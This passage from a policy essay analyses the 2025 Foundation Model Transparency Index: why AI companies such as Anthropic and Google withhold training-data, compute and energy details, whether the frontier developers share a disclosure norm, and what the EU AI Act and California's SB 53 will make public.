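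Wan and colleagues name nine of the ten companies they contacted but did not score. Stability AI and Zhipu AI never replied, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. The paper gives some of their reasons without saying which company gave which. One said it does not see itself as an AI developer. Another said this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, which is hard to believe because the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. A third said its team was too busy. That is more plausible, since a report takes weeks of work across many teams, but AI21 Labs and Writer found the time despite being much smaller than Apple or Microsoft.

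### The reasons companies give

Companies have begun to explain why they don't answer particular questions, which they often left blank in earlier editions. In 2025, Amazon stated that it does not disclose the information for 33 of the 100 indicators, Google for 30, and Anthropic for 27.

Anthropic gave essentially the same reason each time, that the information is proprietary and withholding it protects competitive advantages and intellectual property. Such a general reason is hard to assess by itself, but it can be compared with the disclosures of Google, which competes directly with Anthropic and has similar secrets to protect. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company withholds the purpose of its synthetic data (training material that models generate), the names of the models that generate it, and the purpose of each step in its data processing. Google earned the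 point on all three, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. It explained, for instance, that it uses models to write hostile prompts, which help it find and correct harmful behavior in Gemini. An answer that general reveals little, so Anthropic could probably have answered these questions without much harm to its competitive position.

On licensed data, Anthropic added that naming its sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". That may be true, but the names would help outsiders check whether a developer paid for the material it used, which courts have been asking developers about. Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. The company could also have earned the point on payment terms by stating that its contracts forbid it to discuss them, as IBM did for one supplier, but it did not say this.

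Google gives more specific reasons. It withholds details of its training data mainly because of the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker tries to change how a model behaves by planting or altering material that its developer will later train on. An attacker who knows which sources a developer uses knows where to plant the material. The risk is real for sources that strangers can edit, and Gemini is a more attractive target than IBM's Granite, whose datasets IBM names and links to.

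But Google also gives this reason for indicators where it fits poorly. One indicator covers whether any outside organization has direct access to the training data. IBM named its auditor, and an attacker would learn almost nothing about the data from that. Another covers which of the company's own products supply training data. Meta named its social networks and its chatbot, which an attacker could have guessed. Google gave no reason for withholding the size of its data or the mix of languages in it, where poisoning is hardly a concern.

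Google argues that disclosing training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, would reveal its approach to competitors when combined with the model's size, its architecture and a summary of its data. The argument has some basis, because training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data. Anyone who knows two of the three numbers (operations, parameters and tokens) can therefore estimate the third. For example, the estimate for an IBM model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens, is 5.8 × 10²³ operations, close to the 5.66 × 10²³ that IBM reported, according to Stanford CRFM.

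Google doesn't publish the model's size, the amount of training data, or the compute used to train it. If it disclosed only the compute, competitors would learn the approximate product of the other two, since the Index asks for just one significant figure. A competitor might guess the model's size from its speed and price and then work out how much data Google used, so even this disclosure could help competitors. Still, the argument supports withholding some of these numbers rather than all of them. Google also says that attackers could use the figures to reverse-engineer the model and find security flaws, but it doesn't explain how knowing the compute would help them.

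Google says that energy use can't yet be measured precisely and consistently, and that no standard method exists. But the Index accepts estimates, and IBM produced one from its chip hours. Google's objection is stronger against rankings, because readers will compare figures that companies calculated in different ways.

Wan and colleagues observe that Anthropic and Google both earned the point for disclosing how they protect their model weights from theft, even though secrecy about security measures is easier to defend than secrecy about, for example, the purpose of synthetic data.

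Neither company mentions lawsuits in its answers about data sources, but Wan and colleagues think copyright litigation discourages disclosure about training data. They make a similar point about safety testing, since a company that publishes evidence of a risk could face claims from customers harmed by its model. Competition is easier to cite in public than legal risk, so the reasons companies give may not be the most important ones.

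### Company choice and outside pressure

The Index team believes that a company's transparency depends mostly on how much the company values it, and Stanford HAI presents this as a central finding of the 2025 edition. Wan and colleagues accept that lawsuits and competition push companies toward secrecy about how they build models, but argue that these pressures cannot explain why IBM earned all 34 upstream points while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. They add that the gap remains without those three companies, with one company scoring 0% and another at least 90% in every large upstream topic. Their results support this for data acquisition and compute, but not for training data properties, where Writer scored highest of the remaining companies with 40%.

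IBM is also a weak test case because it faces less pressure to withhold information than most of the other companies. Its model has 8 billion parameters and took about a ninth as many chip hours to train as Meta's two Llama 4 models, so competitors have less to gain from the details. IBM earned five of its 34 upstream points by having nothing to report, since it does not train on customers' prompts and acquired no new data from human workers. A company with a popular chatbot would have to disclose actual information to earn those points.

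Comparing companies in similar positions is more informative. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all build frontier models and sell them to both consumers and businesses. Of the 34 upstream points, Google earned eight and the other three earned at most three each. One would expect such near-uniform secrecy about how they build models if outside pressure mattered a great deal.

The frontier developers differ much more in what they disclose about what happens after release. Seven indicators cover monitoring, such as whether the company has a process for outsiders to report flaws and whether it discloses cases of misuse. OpenAI earned five of these points, Anthropic four, Google three and xAI none. No trade secret or lawsuit prevents xAI from explaining how to report a flaw. So the authors' explanation fits the downstream indicators well but the upstream ones less well, at least among these companies.

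DeepSeek is a partial exception because it disclosed the hardware it used, how long the final training run took, who supplied the computers and how it divided them among its teams. These disclosures earned it four of the nine compute points, compared with one for Google and none for Anthropic or OpenAI. A developer can therefore build a highly capable model and publish some of these details.

Transparency also varies with the type of customer a company serves. Wan and colleagues sort the companies by whether they offer a mobile app, direct access for software developers, or both. The four that serve mainly businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68 points. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 23. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so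 it has reason to ask about the training data and safety tests. IBM's advertising appeals to this concern by contrasting Granite with models "trained on pirated data".

All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which raises scores, but that explains only part of the gap between them and the other companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own reports, and they averaged 36. Amazon, the largest of the four business-focused companies, scored only 39, which is a more serious problem for the idea that selling to businesses makes companies more transparent. The other three account for the entire advantage, and they also build smaller or less prominent models, so the Index can't separate the effect of selling to businesses from the effect of building such models.

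### Whether the leading companies share a norm

If the leading developers had a disclosure norm, a practice they expect one another to follow, their disclosures should look alike, and to some extent they do. The Index scored five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported safety body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their scores range from 31 to 46, while those of the other eight companies range from 14 to 95. Wan and colleagues suggest that the members want to avoid a low ranking but see little to gain from a high one.

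The similarity extends to individual indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. In most of these matches, neither company disclosed enough to earn the point. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both missed the point on 52 indicators and both earned it on 33. Meta is less like the others, matching each on fewer than 70.

Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. Companies with similar lawyers, customers and competitors could separately decide to disclose similar things. Each also has its own reasons to publish much of what they all disclose, since test results attract customers and terms of use help a company defend itself in court. A norm is easier to recognize when following it is inconvenient, as in Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

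Google and other leading AI companies pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on their major new public models. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that critics saw this as breaking both that pledge and another Google had made at an international summit in 2024. Google published a model card about three weeks after the launch, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025). Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page document "meager" and saw signs of "a race to the bottom" on safety and transparency.

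Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller technical report once the final version was available to everyone. It published that report and cites it in its answers to the Index, but Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers questioned the delay.

The dispute is about timing, because Google had called the March release a preview even though the public could use it. If a preview doesn't count as a release, a company can keep its promise while people use an undocumented model for weeks. Yet Google defended its conduct as consistent with the pledge and never claimed the right to publish nothing. This suggests that a norm exists but leaves each company to decide when and how much to publish. Meta went further in the same period by releasing Llama 4 with a model card but no technical report.

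Other voluntary promises have produced uneven results. A study that Wan and colleagues cite found that, of the pledges companies made to the Biden administration, the promise to protect model weights from theft had the least public evidence behind it at the end of 2024. Companies may still have protected their weights well without saying so. Several later described their security measures when the Index team asked, so companies may have disclosed little partly because nobody had asked them a precise question.

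Companies also take part in other voluntary schemes. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answers an international reporting framework's standard questions. The report begins with how the company classifies and evaluates risks, a subject on which OpenAI already scored fairly well in the Index. Voluntary reporting may mostly add detail on subjects a company is already willing to discuss.

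### What the law makes public

Two laws now require some disclosure. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, roughly what the Index calls foundation models, took effect on August 2, 2025, and developers have faced penalties for breaking them since August 2, 2026. Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data, using an official template.

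The summary covers one of the areas where companies score lowest on the Index, and Wan and colleagues expect it to raise scores from 2026. The Act requires little other public disclosure. Developers must document information such as training compute and energy use for regulators who request it. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, only encourages them to consider publishing this documentation.

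The companies that signed the Code, including xAI, which signed only part of it, averaged 45 points in the 2025 Index, while those that did not sign averaged 34. This is weak evidence that the Code works, because the Code came out midway through the team's assessment, too late to have had much effect, and without IBM the gap shrinks from 11 points to four. Mistral, the only EU company in the Index, signed in full and scored 18. However, Wan and colleagues see an effect on the content of some disclosures. For example, Google's latest safety framework covers harmful manipulation, which the Code lists as a systemic risk.

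California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) focuses on severe risks. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, and to notify the state of serious safety incidents. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar legal frameworks.

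Such laws should make it easier to answer at least the Index's question about risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a company would hold back a model or add safeguards. Only seven of the 13 companies disclosed theirs in 2025, and a published risk framework is the natural place for them. But how much the public learns will depend on decisions that California still has to make. Singer and colleagues say these include which companies the rules should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be.

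Neither law requires companies to tell the public what a model cost, how much energy its training took, or how many people use it and for what. Stanford HAI says the whole industry is opaque about four subjects: training data, training compute, usage and effects on society. The EU's summary covers training data, but regulators may not publish much of what they learn about the other three. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favor disclosure "behind closed doors".

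Private disclosure lets a regulator examine details that would help an attacker or a competitor if a company published them, which answers part of Google's objection. But customers, researchers and journalists learn nothing from it directly, and they have to trust that the regulator asks good questions. Secrecy also seems unnecessary for much of the information about impact. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) says the practices that Partnership on AI tracks include sharing usage information and reporting incidents and policy violations. Companies can publish totals for these without revealing how they built the model.

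### Common reporting standards

Some obstacles would shrink if every company had to report the same things in the same way. An agreed method for measuring training energy would remove Google's stated reason for withholding the figure. A rule that covered all developers would also weaken the trade-secret argument, because a company that revealed its compute would learn its competitors' figures in return. A company that fears a copyright lawsuit over its data, however, has the same reason to stay quiet whatever its competitors publish, so legal compulsion probably matters most for disclosure about data.

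*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues for borrowing from financial and sustainability reporting, where companies publish on a regular schedule, in standard formats, and include whatever could change a reader's decision. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope consults for it. The organization has drafted its own recommendations on what companies should tell investors about AI. Investors could press companies harder than researchers can, but they will ask about financial risks first and may have little interest in how a developer pays the people who label its data.

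Their example of useful disclosure is a report Anthropic published in September 2026 on misuse of its models. It describes cases the company disrupted, including a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Cases like this are far better than a count of banned accounts at showing how people misuse a model. But without regular figures that companies calculate the same way, readers can't tell whether misuse is rising or whether Anthropic catches more of it than OpenAI does.
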